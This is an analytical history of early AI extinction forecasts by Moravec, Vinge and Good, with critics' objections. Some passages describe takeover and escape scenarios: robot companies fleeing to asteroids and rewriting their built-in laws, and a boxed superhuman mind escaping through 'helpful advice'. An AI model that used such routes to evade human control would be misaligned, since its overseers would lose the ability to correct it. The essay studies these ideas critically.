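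Borning had already found cases in which one fault defeated a system's protections. In 1975 a fire in a cable tray at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama disabled many of the redundant safety systems. In October 1980 a hardware malfunction brought down the whole ARPANET, an American computer network whose designers had tried to prevent total failures.

These failures were serious but far from human extinction. One of the deadlier computer errors Borning described was a bad snowmelt forecast, which the governor of Nevada blamed for floods that killed six people along the lower Colorado River in 1983. A worldwide computer breakdown could kill vastly more people by interrupting supplies of food, water and medicine, but subsistence farmers who had never depended on computers would probably survive. It would be an existential disaster in Bostrom's sense only if the survivors could never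 rebuild.

### Computers as triggers and as agents

A computer is a trigger if its failure sets off another hazard that kills people, and an agent if it selects the harmful actions itself and can try others when people interfere. The NORAD chip could only have been a trigger, because it had no goal that a war would serve and officers could prevent the harm by rejecting what their screens showed.

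The probability of extinction through a false warning is roughly the probability of a serious false warning, times the probability that it leads to nuclear war, times the probability that the war kills everyone. Computer reliability affects the first two factors. The third depends on nuclear weapons and their effects on the climate, however the war begins. The risk of nuclear war already includes all of this, so Leslie counts it twice in his list.

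Artificial intelligence came into the debate about computer failure mainly because critics thought it was not intelligent enough. In 1983 the Pentagon's research agency proposed a $600 million programme that included an automated assistant for pilots and a system to suggest courses of action in battle. Borning objected that a system built from experts' rules would probably give useful answers only in situations the experts had anticipated. Thompson made the same objection to letting such systems decide on a nuclear launch. They worried that people would trust machines that understood too little, which is almost the opposite of worrying that machines will outthink us.

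An AI system can therefore be a trigger too, if it misreads the evidence and people believe it. This is a danger from AI in the ordinary sense, although the machine need not want power or be cleverer than its makers. The NORAD chip and the millennium bug are not AI risks even in this weaker sense. Fully automatic launch on warning is a borderline case, because the computer would make the final decision by a rule that people had chosen in advance.

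## Machines that replace people: Hans Moravec's forecast

Moravec forecast that robots would become better than people at every kind of work and that, even if nothing malfunctioned, people would eventually disappear because they could not compete. He was cheerful about this idea, and developed it in two books, *Mind Children* (1988) and *Robot* (1999), and in many articles written between them.

His argument has four premises:

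1. We can measure the brain's work in computations per second, and so work out how fast a computer must be to do the same work.
2. The computing power that a given sum of money buys grows exponentially, and will keep growing for decades.
3. With enough computing power, engineers can add abilities to robots in roughly the order in which animals evolved them, until the robots reason like people.
4. Robots that work better and more cheaply than people will beat them in open competition, first for jobs and later for the resources people need to live.

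The first premise is that a computer could do everything the brain does. The mathematician Roger Penrose, reviewing *Mind Children* for The New York Review of Books in 1990, complained that Moravec did not even mention that this was controversial. Moravec defended the premise in *Rise of the Robots*, a 1999 article for Scientific American. He thought it depended on two claims, that physical law accounts for everything the brain does and that computers can simulate physical law. He said he would be proved wrong if computers had as much power as a whole brain and robots still could not master some animal or human skill, because brains must then have something that computers lack.

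### How much computing a brain does

Moravec started with the retina, because biologists understand it unusually well and robot builders had already written programs that do similar work. The retina detects edges and movement in about a million small patches of an image, about ten times a second. Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, estimated that a program needs about 100 instructions for each detection. Multiplying the three numbers gives a billion instructions per second, or 1,000 MIPS (millions of instructions per second).

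Moravec (1993), in *The Age of Robots*, multiplied the retina's billion by 10,000 to get ten trillion computations per second for the whole brain. An average supercomputer of the time could do a billion, so it was too slow by a factor of 10,000. For most of the century computing had improved a thousandfold every twenty years, which is about one doubling every two years. If that continued, the time needed to close the gap would be

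20 × (log 10,000 ÷ log 1,000) = 20 × 4/3 ≈ 27 years,

which gives a date of about 2020. But that date is for a supercomputer, and Moravec thought nobody would tie up such an expensive machine to do what any human could do. The price had to fall too. Moravec (1994), in *Robots Inherit Human Minds*, put the brain's power at a million personal computers. A millionfold improvement takes forty years on the same trend, which fits his expectation of human-level robots in the 2030s.

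By 1998 Moravec had raised his estimate of the computing power needed to match the human brain tenfold, to 100 million MIPS, because he now took the brain to be 100,000 times as large as the retina. This hardly affected his forecast, because computers had begun to double in power every year, and at that rate a tenfold increase takes little more than three years. In 1999 he wrote that personal computers would need another 30 or 40 years "at the present pace" to improve a millionfold. This was more cautious than his own figures implied, since doubling every year would produce that improvement in about 20 years.

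Moravec's earlier forecasts had been much too optimistic. He told Charles Platt, who profiled him for Wired in 1995, that in the 1970s he had expected an array of cheap microcomputers to match a human by the mid-1980s. Around 1978 he decided it would take another 20 years and a supercomputer (Platt, in *Superhumanism*).

Moravec found some support for his estimate of the brain's computing power in chess. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, using special chips that did the work of a 3-million-MIPS computer. This was one-thirtieth of Moravec's figure for the brain, and he thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply about a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess. But nobody had measured that fraction. Moravec got it by dividing the machine's power by his own estimate for the brain, so it is poor evidence that the estimate was right.

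### The four generations of robots

By 1965 computers could prove theorems and solve calculus problems about as well as college freshmen. But when researchers gave them cameras and arms a few years later, the machines took hours to find and pick up a few blocks. In 1979 Moravec's own robot needed five hours to travel 90 feet, and it reached its goal only three times out of four.

Moravec thought human abstract reasoning was fairly easy for machines to match because it was perhaps less than 100,000 years old. Seeing and moving, skills we share with lizards, were hard because animals had spent hundreds of millions of years getting good at them. He expected robots to acquire those skills in roughly the order that animals had.

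| Generation | Dates given in 1993 | Power given in 1993 (MIPS) | Power given in 1999 (MIPS) | Comparable animal | New ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2000–2010 | 1,000 | 5,000 | Reptile | Moving about and handling objects in ordinary surroundings |
| Second | 2010–2020 | 30,000 | 100,000 | Mouse or other small mammal | Learning from success and failure |
| Third | 2020–2030 | 1,000,000 | 5,000,000 | Monkey | Simulating the world before acting |
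| Fourth | 2030–2040 | 3,000,000 | 100,000,000 | Human | Abstract reasoning |

The 1993 figure for the fourth generation is probably a misprint. It is lower than Moravec's estimate for the brain at the time, and the 1994 version of the article has 30,000,000.

A first-generation robot would run programs for jobs such as cleaning and have what Moravec called "the personality of a washing machine". If it got stuck in a cramped corner of the kitchen, its owner would have to rearrange the room or get new software. A second-generation robot would try several ways of doing the job and come to prefer those that worked. A third-generation robot would rehearse the job in a simulation first, and could learn a new one by watching somebody do it.

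The fourth generation would combine the simulation with reasoning. If the robot heard that water was running in the bath, it would work out that the bath was going to overflow and turn off the tap. Its owner could also give it much broader orders, such as "earn a living" or "make a smarter robot". From then on, robots could design their successors, the step on which Vinge based his idea of the singularity.

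### How robot industries could price people out

Moravec expected economic trouble long before robots reached human level. As robots took over farming and manufacturing, people would earn their living by providing services to one another. But they would still have to buy food and goods from the automated companies, which would have little reason to buy anything in return. In the extreme case, the robots would fill warehouses with goods that nobody could afford. He proposed taxing the companies to pay everyone a pension, starting at an ever earlier age and finally at birth.

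In a passage of *Robot* that Joy later quoted, Moravec describes a completely free market in which robot industries compete with one another for matter, energy and space, driving prices beyond what people can pay. Humans would die out because they could not afford to live, even if the robots were not hostile. For example, a field might either feed ten people or hold solar panels for a factory. The factory would outbid the people if it could earn more from the field than they could pay for their food.

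For higher prices to drive everyone to extinction, machines would have to end up with people's property as well as their jobs. Higher prices also make the owners of fields richer, and people who kept their land and shares could live off them even if nobody wanted their labour. Moravec pointed out in 1993 that automation replaces workers but leaves owners in place unless they sell. In 1999 he predicted corporations with no human employees or investors, which would bring machine ownership closer.

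Moravec expected humans to limit the free market on Earth. They would keep the vote and use it to make the companies go on supporting them. They would also build corporate law into the companies' programming, much as Asimov's fictional robots are built to obey three laws. Extra rules would break up companies that grew too large and require the rest to act together against any that went rogue.

These protections depend heavily on voters' judgement. In the same article, Moravec predicts that the companies will study their customers' minds closely enough to steer them "like adults redirecting toddlers". He does not explain why the companies could not do the same to voters.

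Moravec described how the companies might escape human control by leaving the planet. High taxes on Earth and the need for large, dangerous experiments would lead them to move their research to asteroids. If a parent company went bankrupt, its research colony would carry on without customers, taxes or voters, and could gradually rewrite its built-in laws. Humans who wanted to become superintelligent would have to leave too, giving up their pension and their vote in exchange for enough money to buy a home in space. Moravec called these former companies and former humans "Exes".

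The Exes would compete, and any that fell behind would probably be "eaten" by others, which would take over their space, materials and energy. Moravec thought this might routinely happen to humans who stayed on Earth too long. He placed this stage in 2100 and beyond. He told Platt that the takeover would be "swift and painless", and that his whole projection was at least 50 per cent probable. When Platt objected that the system of controls looked unstable, Moravec agreed and said that getting the laws right would be the most important thing humanity ever did.

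In Moravec's forecast, machines replace people through competition, although the last step looks a lot like a robot takeover. Until then, people on Earth would have kept their income and legal rights. They would lose everything because much more powerful beings wanted the planet for something else.

### Why Moravec welcomed machine descendants

Moravec denied that this would be extinction. He told Platt that the robots would be a continuation of humanity, just as children are a continuation of their parents' generation. He expected robots to learn everything from us at first and to keep many of our values. He thought they might even bring us back to life by calculating the past in enough detail to simulate everyone who had ever lived.

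The comparison with children leaves out the danger in Moravec's forecast, which is that robots would outbid people for food. Children also continue the human species after their parents die, but the robots would have to inherit a good deal from us before their survival could count as ours. Resurrection is even less reassuring, since Penrose called the idea of calculating the past in this way "a total misconception", because nobody could ever know the present state of the world accurately enough.

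*Mind Children* had also described a way for people to join the machines. A robot surgeon replaces the patient's brain with a computer simulation, one thin layer at a time. The patient stays awake and can press a button to compare each simulated layer with the original before the surgeon removes the tissue. At the end, the skull is empty and the mind has moved to a machine.

Penrose found this passage horrific and doubted that the button would prove anything. A patient might not notice losing one small piece of brain, and as more was removed, there would be less of the patient left to notice. His objection is serious because the test relies on the judgement of the mind that may be disappearing.

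Moravec also had practical reasons for welcoming machine descendants. He said humanity would sooner or later face something it could not deal with, such as an incurable disease, an unstable sun or a large comet, and beings that had remade themselves would be more likely to survive. He thus used several standard extinction risks as arguments for replacing the human body. He also complained that people die just as they start to understand things, and that they had already played out most of the interesting human stories.

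Moravec thought nobody could stop machines from replacing people. In a talk answering Bill Joy at the symposium *Will Spiritual Robots Replace Humanity by 2100*, he put the possibility of stopping such technologies at "essentially zero", because even a slightly better process lets one company grow at another's expense. He recalled the advice to American manufacturers in the 1980s to automate, emigrate or evaporate. This competition may be a good reason to expect replacement, but it doesn't make replacement desirable.

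Some critics thought Moravec's whole outlook was dangerous. Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, complained that *Mind Children* was as dangerous as *Mein Kampf*.

### Whether faster computers would be enough

Critics in the 1990s often objected that computing power is not intelligence. After fifty years of work, the best robots were still roughly at the level of insects, and many experienced researchers thought human-level machines were centuries away.

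Moravec replied that AI researchers had not been getting much of the new computing power. The cost of computing fell enormously between 1960 and 1990, but the money for each project fell with it, so most AI programs ran on about 1 MIPS throughout that period. After 1990 the power available to them doubled every year, reaching 500 MIPS by 1998. In those years programs began to read text and recognise speech, and in 1995 an experimental vehicle steered itself for more than 95 per cent of a drive across the United States.

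The timing fits Moravec's theory, but Hanson (1998), in *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper*, questioned how much it showed. Moravec's examples came from fields such as chess and image recognition, which many researchers had avoided because progress depended on fast computers. They preferred problems that seemed to be limited by how much a program knew, which faster hardware would not necessarily help solve. Moravec answered that most human intelligence is unconscious, and needs trillions of operations per second as well as a vast store of knowledge.

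Hanson also asked why, if hardware determined the pace of progress, nobody proposed firing most AI researchers and buying supercomputers for the rest. Moravec worked out an example in which 1,000 researchers with ordinary workstations would reach human-level AI in 20 years. If half of them were fired and the savings spent on computers, the rest would have enough computing power a year sooner. Ten researchers with all the money would have enough in year 14, but he thought ten people could not do all the necessary trial and error by then. He therefore accepted that progress depended on research as well as hardware, but insisted that hardware was the main limit at the time.

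Wlodzislaw Duch, a researcher in computational intelligence, wrote in the same exchange that AI needed the right structure as well as speed, and that nobody yet knew how to represent everyday knowledge in a machine. Moravec replied that a human brain is only about 1,000 times the size of a mouse's, while computers had been short of human brainpower by a factor of a hundred million. He thought it unreasonable to judge AI's methods by their results on such weak machines. That seems fair, but it does not show that the methods would work on more powerful machines.

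Anders Sandberg doubted that the retina was a good guide to the rest of the brain, because it is flat and highly specialised. He made his own rough estimate from the connections between groups of neurons in the cortex and got 10 billion MIPS, a hundred times Moravec's figure. Even an error that large would delay the forecast by only about 13 years at the old rate of growth, and by less than seven if computers doubled in power every year. The forecast depends much more on whether the growth continues and whether researchers can develop the software.

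Rob Kling, who organised a 1999 conference on the subject, asked who would pay for superintelligent machines when industry wanted machines for specific, limited tasks (Los Angeles Times' *Are Computers on a Pathway to Replace the Human Species?*). Moravec's forecast did not require a customer for superintelligence in 1999, but it did require each generation of robots to sell at a profit before anyone built the next. He expected to begin with better factory vehicles and a robot vacuum cleaner.

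Moravec's hardware forecast has been fairly accurate. Grace (2015) found that recent hardware prices were in line with his earlier estimates. Nvidia's RTX 5090, a graphics card launched in 2025 at about 2,000 dollars, can perform roughly 100 trillion arithmetic operations a second, which was his later estimate for the brain. But the versatile household robots he expected by 2010 did not arrive on time.

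### Penrose on computation and the mind

Penrose attacked the assumption behind the first premise. In his 1990 review, he described three views of the mind. The first, which he attributed to Moravec, is that thinking is computation and that any machine that carries out the right computation is conscious. The second, associated with the philosopher John Searle, is that a computer could imitate everything the brain does without being conscious. The third, Penrose's own, is that conscious thought involves something that no computer could even imitate.

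Humans would avoid being replaced only if Penrose's own view was correct. If Searle was right, Penrose wrote, computers could still take over, and the planet would be in the hands of "insentient robots". This is close to Leslie's worry about replacement.

Penrose's case against computation relies on a theorem of the logician Kurt Gödel, which shows that for any consistent formal system that includes basic arithmetic, there is a true statement the system cannot prove. Suppose some formal system captured all the methods of proof available to human mathematicians. Because they trust their own methods, they would have to accept that the system was consistent, and therefore that the statement it could not prove was true. But then they would know something that the system could not prove, which contradicts the supposition. Penrose concluded that no such system, and so no computer program, could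 capture human mathematical understanding.

Moravec (1995), in *Roger Penrose's Gravitonic Brains*, replied with a comic dialogue between Penrose and a future robot. The robot offers him the sentence "Penrose must err to believe this sentence." If Penrose believes it, he makes a mistake, so the sentence is true. The robot can see that it is true, but Penrose cannot consistently believe it. By Penrose's reasoning, this should make the robot superior. The robot adds that the program its society uses to certify proofs is too large for Penrose to read in a lifetime, and that the program's Gödel statements are even longer.

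Penrose (1996) replied that Moravec and most other critics had not addressed his central argument. Chalmers (1995) had addressed it in *Minds, Machines, and Mathematics*, objecting that a reasoner cannot consistently know that its own reasoning is sound. Penrose thought he could avoid the contradiction by considering only one simple type of mathematical statement, which says that a particular computation will never finish.

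Moravec's joke shows that the ability to endorse a statement about oneself is a poor test of intelligence, since humans would sometimes fail it too. The joke does not refute this more careful version, though. Even if Penrose was right about mathematicians, the economic part of the forecast could still come true. A robot does not have to recognise the truth of its own Gödel statement to run a factory or outbid a farmer for land. Penrose would have to show that the missing understanding mattered in that kind of work. He believed that careful enough questioning would eventually expose a computer that lacked this understanding, but the Gödel argument does not establish that.

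### What the catalogues borrowed and dropped

The catalogues repeated Moravec's conclusions but left out most of his reasoning. Leslie reported the forecast and some researchers' approval of it, Discover used Moravec's date of 2040, and Joy used the passage about prices. None of them worked through the retina calculation, so their readers could not see that Moravec derived the date from a measurement of one small piece of tissue and a trend in computer prices.

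Leslie names nobody, so he may not have been drawing on Moravec directly when he mentioned an expert who had announced that he was working towards human replacement. But the Wired profile, published the year before Leslie's article, makes Moravec a stronger candidate. In it, Moravec says of expanding what is possible beyond human limits, "that, here, is my purpose." Other researchers held similar views, so the identification remains uncertain.

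Leslie's version also lacks the economic route to extinction, so it does not fully explain how computers might themselves soon be "working towards" replacing people. Moravec's robots would do so unintentionally, by competing with one another for the things people need to live. Leslie leaves out the taxes, pensions and built-in laws that Moravec proposed to keep humans comfortable in the meantime as well.

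## Superhuman intelligence: Vernor Vinge's singularity

Moravec expected robots to catch up with people over about forty years, one ability at a time. Vinge was more interested in what would happen once something cleverer than a human existed. *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) predicted that we would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and that the human era would end shortly afterwards. Vinge presented the paper at a symposium that NASA helped sponsor. The magazine Whole Earth Review printed a slightly changed version, *Technological Singularity*, that winter.

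### Four routes and a range of dates

Vinge thought superhuman intelligence could arrive in four ways:

- Engineers build computers that are "awake" and more intelligent than people.
- A large computer network and its users "wake up" as a single superhuman mind.
- People work so closely with computers that the combination counts as superhuman.
- Biologists improve the human brain itself.

Of the superhuman beings Vinge described, only the computers on their own would be AI in the usual sense, since the others would be at least partly human. Vinge used the name "intelligence amplification" for research on networks and on closer links between people and computers. He thought it was probably an easier route to superhuman intelligence than AI, because evolution had already solved the hardest problems in building a human mind. He remarked that someone with a PhD and a good workstation could probably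 already get full marks on any written intelligence test.

All the routes except the biological one depend on better hardware. Vinge based his forecast largely on the steady improvement in computers, for which he cited Moravec's *Mind Children*. Platt had pointed out to him that AI enthusiasts had been making the same promise for thirty years, so Vinge committed himself to dates, saying he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030.

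Vinge also described what people would see if he was wrong. At a 1992 workshop on building a machine that thinks, most participants accepted Moravec's estimate that computers would match the brain's power in ten to forty years. A minority thought single neurons might do far more computing than most people supposed, in which case the computers of the day might be too weak by a factor of ten billion. If the minority was right, or Penrose was right about the limits of computers, Vinge expected hardware to improve more slowly from the early 2000s because engineers could not automate the increasingly complex design work.

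### Good's intelligence explosion

The statistician I. J. Good had already explained why superhuman machines might improve very quickly. Vinge quoted the argument that Good made in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965):

1. An ultraintelligent machine is one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
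3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design better machines than people can.
4. The better machines could do the same, and this "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind.

Good concluded that people would never need to invent anything else, provided the machine was docile enough to tell them how to control it. His definition implies that the machine could design better machines than people can. The explosion also assumes that the machines get better at finding improvements at least as fast as improvements get harder to find.

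Vinge supported the idea with a comparison from evolution. Animals often adapt no faster than natural selection allows, because the only test of a change is whether the animals that have it survive. People can solve many problems thousands of times faster than natural selection by trying things out in their heads. He thought a machine that could run such trials much faster than people would be as far beyond us as we are beyond the lower animals.

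Vinge complained that Good had not pursued the most disturbing consequences. He argued that such a machine would not be humanity's tool, any more than humans are the tools of rabbits or chimpanzees. This is a fair criticism of the passage Vinge quoted, but Good had been blunter a few years earlier. In *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, Good (1959) wrote that the explosion might lead to a utopia or to the extermination of the human race, depending on how the machines handled it. He thought it most important to give them the aim of serving people. Good, a statistician, had therefore raised the possibility of human extinction by self-improving machines in a technical report twenty years before Asimov's catalogue. By 1965 he also saw such a machine as a protection, arguing that human survival depended on building one early.

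Vinge's own contribution was mainly the claim about unpredictability. The mathematician John von Neumann had used the word "singularity" in the 1950s for a point beyond which human affairs could not continue as we know them, but Vinge thought von Neumann had ordinary technical progress in mind. Vinge wrote that science fiction writers had already run into "an opaque wall across the future". They had once set their strangest stories millions of years ahead, but now found that careful extrapolation led to the unknowable quite soon. He thought the event might surprise even the researchers who caused it, and that the world might be unrecognisable within a month or two, or even a day or two.

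### Why Vinge thought nobody could stop or control it

Vinge believed that if the singularity could happen, it would. He argued that every advance in automation gives its owner an economic, military or even artistic advantage, so a government that bans such research only ensures that somebody else gets there first. Progress would therefore continue even if every government understood the danger and was terrified of it. Moravec gave much the same reason for thinking that nobody could stop the robots. The argument works well against a ban in one country, but less well against a ban that all the leading countries could enforce on one another. Vinge did not discuss how such an agreement might work or fail.

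The engineer Eric Drexler had proposed confining superhuman machines so that people could examine their results and use them safely. Vinge asked readers to imagine being locked in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly than they do. Ten years of planning by the prisoner would seem like about five minutes to the masters. Vinge had little doubt that the prisoner would eventually think of "helpful advice" that would also let them escape.

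The prisoner in this example is only a fast human, which Vinge called weak superhumanity. Strong superhumanity would mean a better kind of mind. He pointed out that a dog's mind running at very high speed might never have a human insight, even after a thousand years of experience. If speed alone is enough to escape, a strongly superhuman mind should find it easier. But Vinge assumed that the masters would read the prisoner's advice and act on it, and he did not consider how much they could safely learn from answers they could check.

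The other way to control the machine is to build rules into its mind, like Asimov's laws for robots. Vinge liked the idea of a willing slave with a thousand times his own abilities. But he thought any rules strict enough to be safe would make the machine clearly less capable than one without them, so competition would push people to leave the rules out and build the more dangerous version, even if they knew how to write the rules.

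### Extinction and other outcomes

Vinge wrote that the physical extinction of the human race was one possibility, but that it might not be the scariest. He gave no probability for it and didn't explain how it would happen. He came closest to an explanation when he repeated Drexler's remark that governments with tools as powerful as nanotechnology might decide they no longer needed citizens.

Vinge was more frightened by how people treat animals. A superhuman world would still have uses for minds of roughly human ability, such as running small devices or serving as parts of larger minds. Some of these minds might be so single-minded that we would put them in a mental hospital. None would be flesh-and-blood humans, but they might be the closest thing to humans left. Bostrom's later definition of an existential risk could cover this world, because intelligence would survive in it but perhaps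 very little of what we value would.

Vinge had hoped that intelligence amplification would be safer because people would at least take part, but he ended up unsure. He thought that amplifying individuals would create "a rather sinister elite", and that a mind engineers built from scratch might be kinder than humans, who evolved through millions of years of deadly competition. He still believed people could influence the outcome because they would set the initial conditions, though he admitted that it might not be clear how they should use that influence.

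### How Vinge's forecast differs from Moravec's

Moravec and Vinge based their forecasts on the same hardware trend, and both expected machines to take people's jobs. Moravec described a gradual loss of control through economic competition after machines reached human level. Vinge instead expected the important changes after that point to happen too fast for laws or markets to adjust, and thought nobody could predict what they would be.

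Vinge drew a similar contrast in 1998. He described Moravec's forecast as a "soft-takeoff" scenario, in which old-style humans keep the Earth while ruthless competition goes on elsewhere. He wrote that a slow transition would be much safer, and he hoped for one, but he still expected a very fast one. The worst case he could think of, and the most specific route to human extinction he gave, was a sudden take-off during an arms race. In this scenario, two states each have a military programme to build a superhuman mind, and each believes that whoever finishes first will win for good. They spy on each other with better and better technology, and in the final hours fear of each other makes them rush and take very large risks. Vinge thought this "might be a real extinction event".

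### The 1998 objections

Vinge wrote about the arms race in response to critics. In 1998, Hanson invited 34 people to comment on Vinge's singularity idea, and thirteen did, as he explains in *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*. Good and Moravec were among those invited, but neither commented. Vinge answered the comments, and the argument then moved for two weeks to the Extropians email list, whose members were enthusiastic about radical technological change.

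Hanson himself criticized the assumption behind Good's explosion, arguing that people usually make the easy improvements first, so the task gets harder as they get better at it. Computers had been making engineers more productive for decades, yet chips were not improving at a faster rate, because they had become harder to design. Suppose a machine takes two years to design a successor that works twice as fast. If every design is equally difficult, the next will take one year, the one after that six months, and any number of generations will fit into four years. If each design is twice as difficult as the last, every generation will take two years.

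Vinge's reply to Hanson dealt mainly with unpredictability, but he raised a similar possibility in his reply to the philosopher Max More. In "Murphy's Counterpoint to Moore's Law", he imagined that the best possible software improves only with the logarithm of hardware power. Each doubling of hardware power would then add the same fixed amount of improvement, and large systems would keep failing. Vinge did not claim that this was true, but he suggested that in such a world the millennium bug would be the first famous example of the problem. He thus treated the bug, which Leslie had offered as evidence of danger, as a possible sign that superhuman machines would never arrive.

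Max More doubted that a few superintelligent machines could transform the world overnight, even if somebody built them. The machines would need money, experiments, factories and the cooperation of slower people, so he expected "a Surge, not a Singularity". The physicist and novelist Gregory Benford similarly thought that anyone who went through the singularity would still depend on the rest of humanity for physical necessities. Vinge answered Benford that such beings would soon have their own infrastructure. The disagreement matters for extinction risk because machines that need people to keep the power on have a strong reason not to let them die out.

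The physicist Michael Nielsen asked why superintelligent machines should want to dominate us, since humans and bacteria flourish on the same planet, largely because they occupy different niches. Vinge agreed that this was plausible, and suggested that the machines might prefer the surface of a neutron star, where they could process data faster. But he worried that second- and third-rate superhumans might be stuck on Earth with us.

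The most common objection was to Vinge's claim that superhuman minds would be unknowable. He had compared humans to goldfish trying to understand people. Hanson replied that goldfish fail because they cannot think abstractly, and that humans, who can, could probably understand the general nature of a much better mind. Bostrom added that a superintelligence would probably have whatever values its makers gave it, and that people could predict a good deal from those values. He allowed that a serious mistake might give it unintended values, and did not think it implausible that a superintelligence's sole purpose could be to turn the universe into as many park benches as possible.

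Vinge admitted that he had no decisive answer to Hanson. His intuition still favoured the strong claim, but he found it increasingly plausible that the self-aware part of a superhuman mind would be no deeper than a person, only with extraordinarily good intuition. He retreated to the claim that progress would become "qualitatively less understandable". When Vinge (1998), in *Singularity*, repeated this to the email list, Hanson complained that it seemed to mean little more than "big changes will come when we get superhumans". Hanson had a point, since most of the force of the word "singularity" came from the stronger claim. But the concession makes little difference to the risk of extinction, because machines could kill people for reasons that people understand, as in Bostrom's park bench example.

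### Whether the catalogues used Vinge

Asimov's 1979 book could not have discussed Vinge's singularity, because Vinge began speaking about it only in the 1980s. But Good had already published a paper with an argument about self-improving machines, which Asimov could have used.

Leslie could have drawn on Vinge's work, but neither his 1996 article nor his 1999 abstract names Vinge or describes an intelligence explosion. These summaries contain none of Vinge's distinctive ideas, though the book's bibliography may cite him.

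The Discover list, which relies on Moravec, also omits Vinge. Joy does not name Vinge either, but he comes closer to Vinge's idea. He worries about intelligent robots that could make improved copies of themselves, which resembles Good's feedback.

The catalogues lack the idea of a sudden change that nobody can see past, which is stronger evidence than their missing citations, since magazine writers often leave out their sources. Vinge's paper was not hard to find. It had appeared in a magazine as well as in NASA's proceedings, and he was giving talks on it. Broderick (2001), in *Excerpts from The Spike*, describes a talk in San Diego in February 1995 at which Vinge joked that fans had settled on 13 May 2014 as the date of the singularity. Some people were also reading both literatures. Bostrom recommended Leslie's book on the Extropians mailing list in August 1998, a month before the argument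 about Vinge began there, and in 2002 he gave superintelligence its own entry in his list of existential risks.

Moravec was probably easier than Vinge to cite in a list of extinction risks. Such a list needs a cause of extinction, and preferably a date, and Moravec gave both. Vinge gave a range of dates for the arrival of superhuman intelligence, but said that nobody could know what would follow.

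### Vinge's dates in 2026

In December 2026, Vinge's range still has four years to run. Its early end passed without superhuman intelligence, but hardware has not levelled off, as he expected it would if he was wrong. Another sign he described has appeared. In 1998 he wrote that the singularity was likely if engineers of very powerful systems turned from conventional programming to methods more like biology. The leading AI systems are now neural networks, which engineers train on examples instead of programming rule by rule. These systems write much of the code at the companies that develop them, so a partial version of Good's feedback has begun, although people still direct the research.

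## Robots in Asimov's book, Discover magazine and Bill Joy's essay

Moravec and Vinge wrote mainly about machines, while Asimov, Powell and Joy listed them among other dangers. Asimov put computers with the threats to civilisation, Powell put robots with the ways humanity might wilfully destroy itself, and Joy put robots with genetic engineering and nanotechnology.

### Asimov's five classes of catastrophe

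Asimov, in *Las Amenazas de Nuestro Mundo*, the Spanish translation of *A Choice of Catastrophes*, defines his classes by how much each would destroy:

1. A first-class catastrophe makes the whole universe unfit for life, for example by collapsing it.
2. A second-class catastrophe happens to the sun and makes the solar system uninhabitable.
3. A third-class catastrophe makes life impossible on Earth. Asteroids, volcanoes and ice ages come under this heading.
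4. A fourth-class catastrophe ends human life, but other species survive and go on evolving. Asimov includes disease and nuclear war here.
5. A fifth-class catastrophe destroys civilisation and leaves people to live in primitive misery for an indefinite time.

Each class is less destructive than the one before, but Asimov thought each was also closer and more dangerous. He ended his introduction by suggesting that people might be able to avoid every catastrophe.

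Computers come last in Asimov's scheme, after population, education and technology in "The dangers of victory", the final chapter of the fifth class. According to a reader's review on LibraryThing, Asimov covers computerisation only briefly. The critic at Kirkus Reviews named overpopulation, pollution, limited resources and war as the routes to a fifth-class catastrophe, and did not mention computers.

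The position of computers in the book suggests that Asimov saw them as a problem for civilisation, not a possible cause of human extinction. If he had expected machines to wipe us out, the natural place for them would have been the fourth class, which has a section on "non-human intelligence". But the LibraryThing reviewer says this part of the book is about conflicts with other species, so Asimov probably used the phrase to mean living things.

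The chapter headings don't show what Asimov thought computers might do, or even that he thought they were dangerous. Education is in the same chapter, and he is very unlikely to have thought it would bring down civilisation. He may have discussed computers partly as a remedy.

Asimov had also long been tired of dangerous robots. In his introduction to *The Complete Robot*, a collection of his stories, he recalls that by his late teens, in the late 1930s, he had read enough science fiction to divide robot stories into two kinds. He came to find "Robot-as-Menace" stories unbearable and preferred the much rarer "Robot-as-Pathos" stories, in which cruel people mistreated lovable robots. The robot takeover was therefore a stale plot before anyone had built a general-purpose electronic computer, and well before researchers started trying to make machines intelligent.

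The robots in Asimov's stories obeyed three laws. A robot may not injure a person or, by doing nothing, allow a person to come to harm. It must obey people, unless that would break the first law. It must protect itself, unless that would break either of the other two. Joy, who read the stories as a teenager, called these laws the most famous view of how robots should behave.

### Discover's twenty endings

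Powell divided the Discover list into four groups:

| Group | Entries |
|---|---|
| Natural disasters | (1) asteroid impact; (2) gamma-ray burst; (3) collapse of the vacuum; (4) rogue black holes; (5) giant solar flares; (6) reversal of Earth's magnetic field; (7) flood-basalt volcanism; (8) global epidemics |
| Human-triggered disasters | (9) global warming; (10) ecosystem collapse; (11) biotech disaster; (12) particle accelerator mishap; (13) nanotechnology disaster; (14) environmental toxins |
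| Willful self-destruction | (15) global war; (16) robots take over; (17) mass insanity |
| A greater force is directed against us | (18) alien invasion; (19) divine intervention; (20) someone wakes up and realizes it was all a dream |

Powell starts the entry on robots by summarizing the usual plot, in which smart robots turn against their makers and take over the world. He responds "Yawn" and points out that after decades of such films and comic books there are still no smart robots.

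Powell then turns to Moravec, who "remains a believer" and expects machines to match human intelligence, and perhaps human consciousness, by 2040. The rest of the entry is about people merging with machines rather than machines taking over. Moravec expects the two to merge into "postbiologicals" with much greater mental powers. Marvin Minsky, an artificial intelligence researcher at MIT, expects people to download their brains into mechanical bodies and draw on almost unlimited files of information and experience. Powell says this would be either the end of humanity or the next stage of evolution, depending on your point of view.

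The entry's only forecast date is 2040, for machines as intelligent as people. Powell gives no date for a takeover or human extinction, and says only that the merger is "quite a few years away".

Powell spends the rest of the entry on virtual reality. When the first headsets went on sale around 1989, journalists called them electronic LSD, and sociologists worried that our culture or even our species would wither away. The worry faded after people tried the headsets, which Powell compares to playing Pac-Man with a bowling ball taped to your head. This episode is poor evidence about robots. People stopped worrying because the headsets were bad, so it doesn't show what would happen if a technology worked as well as its promoters hoped.

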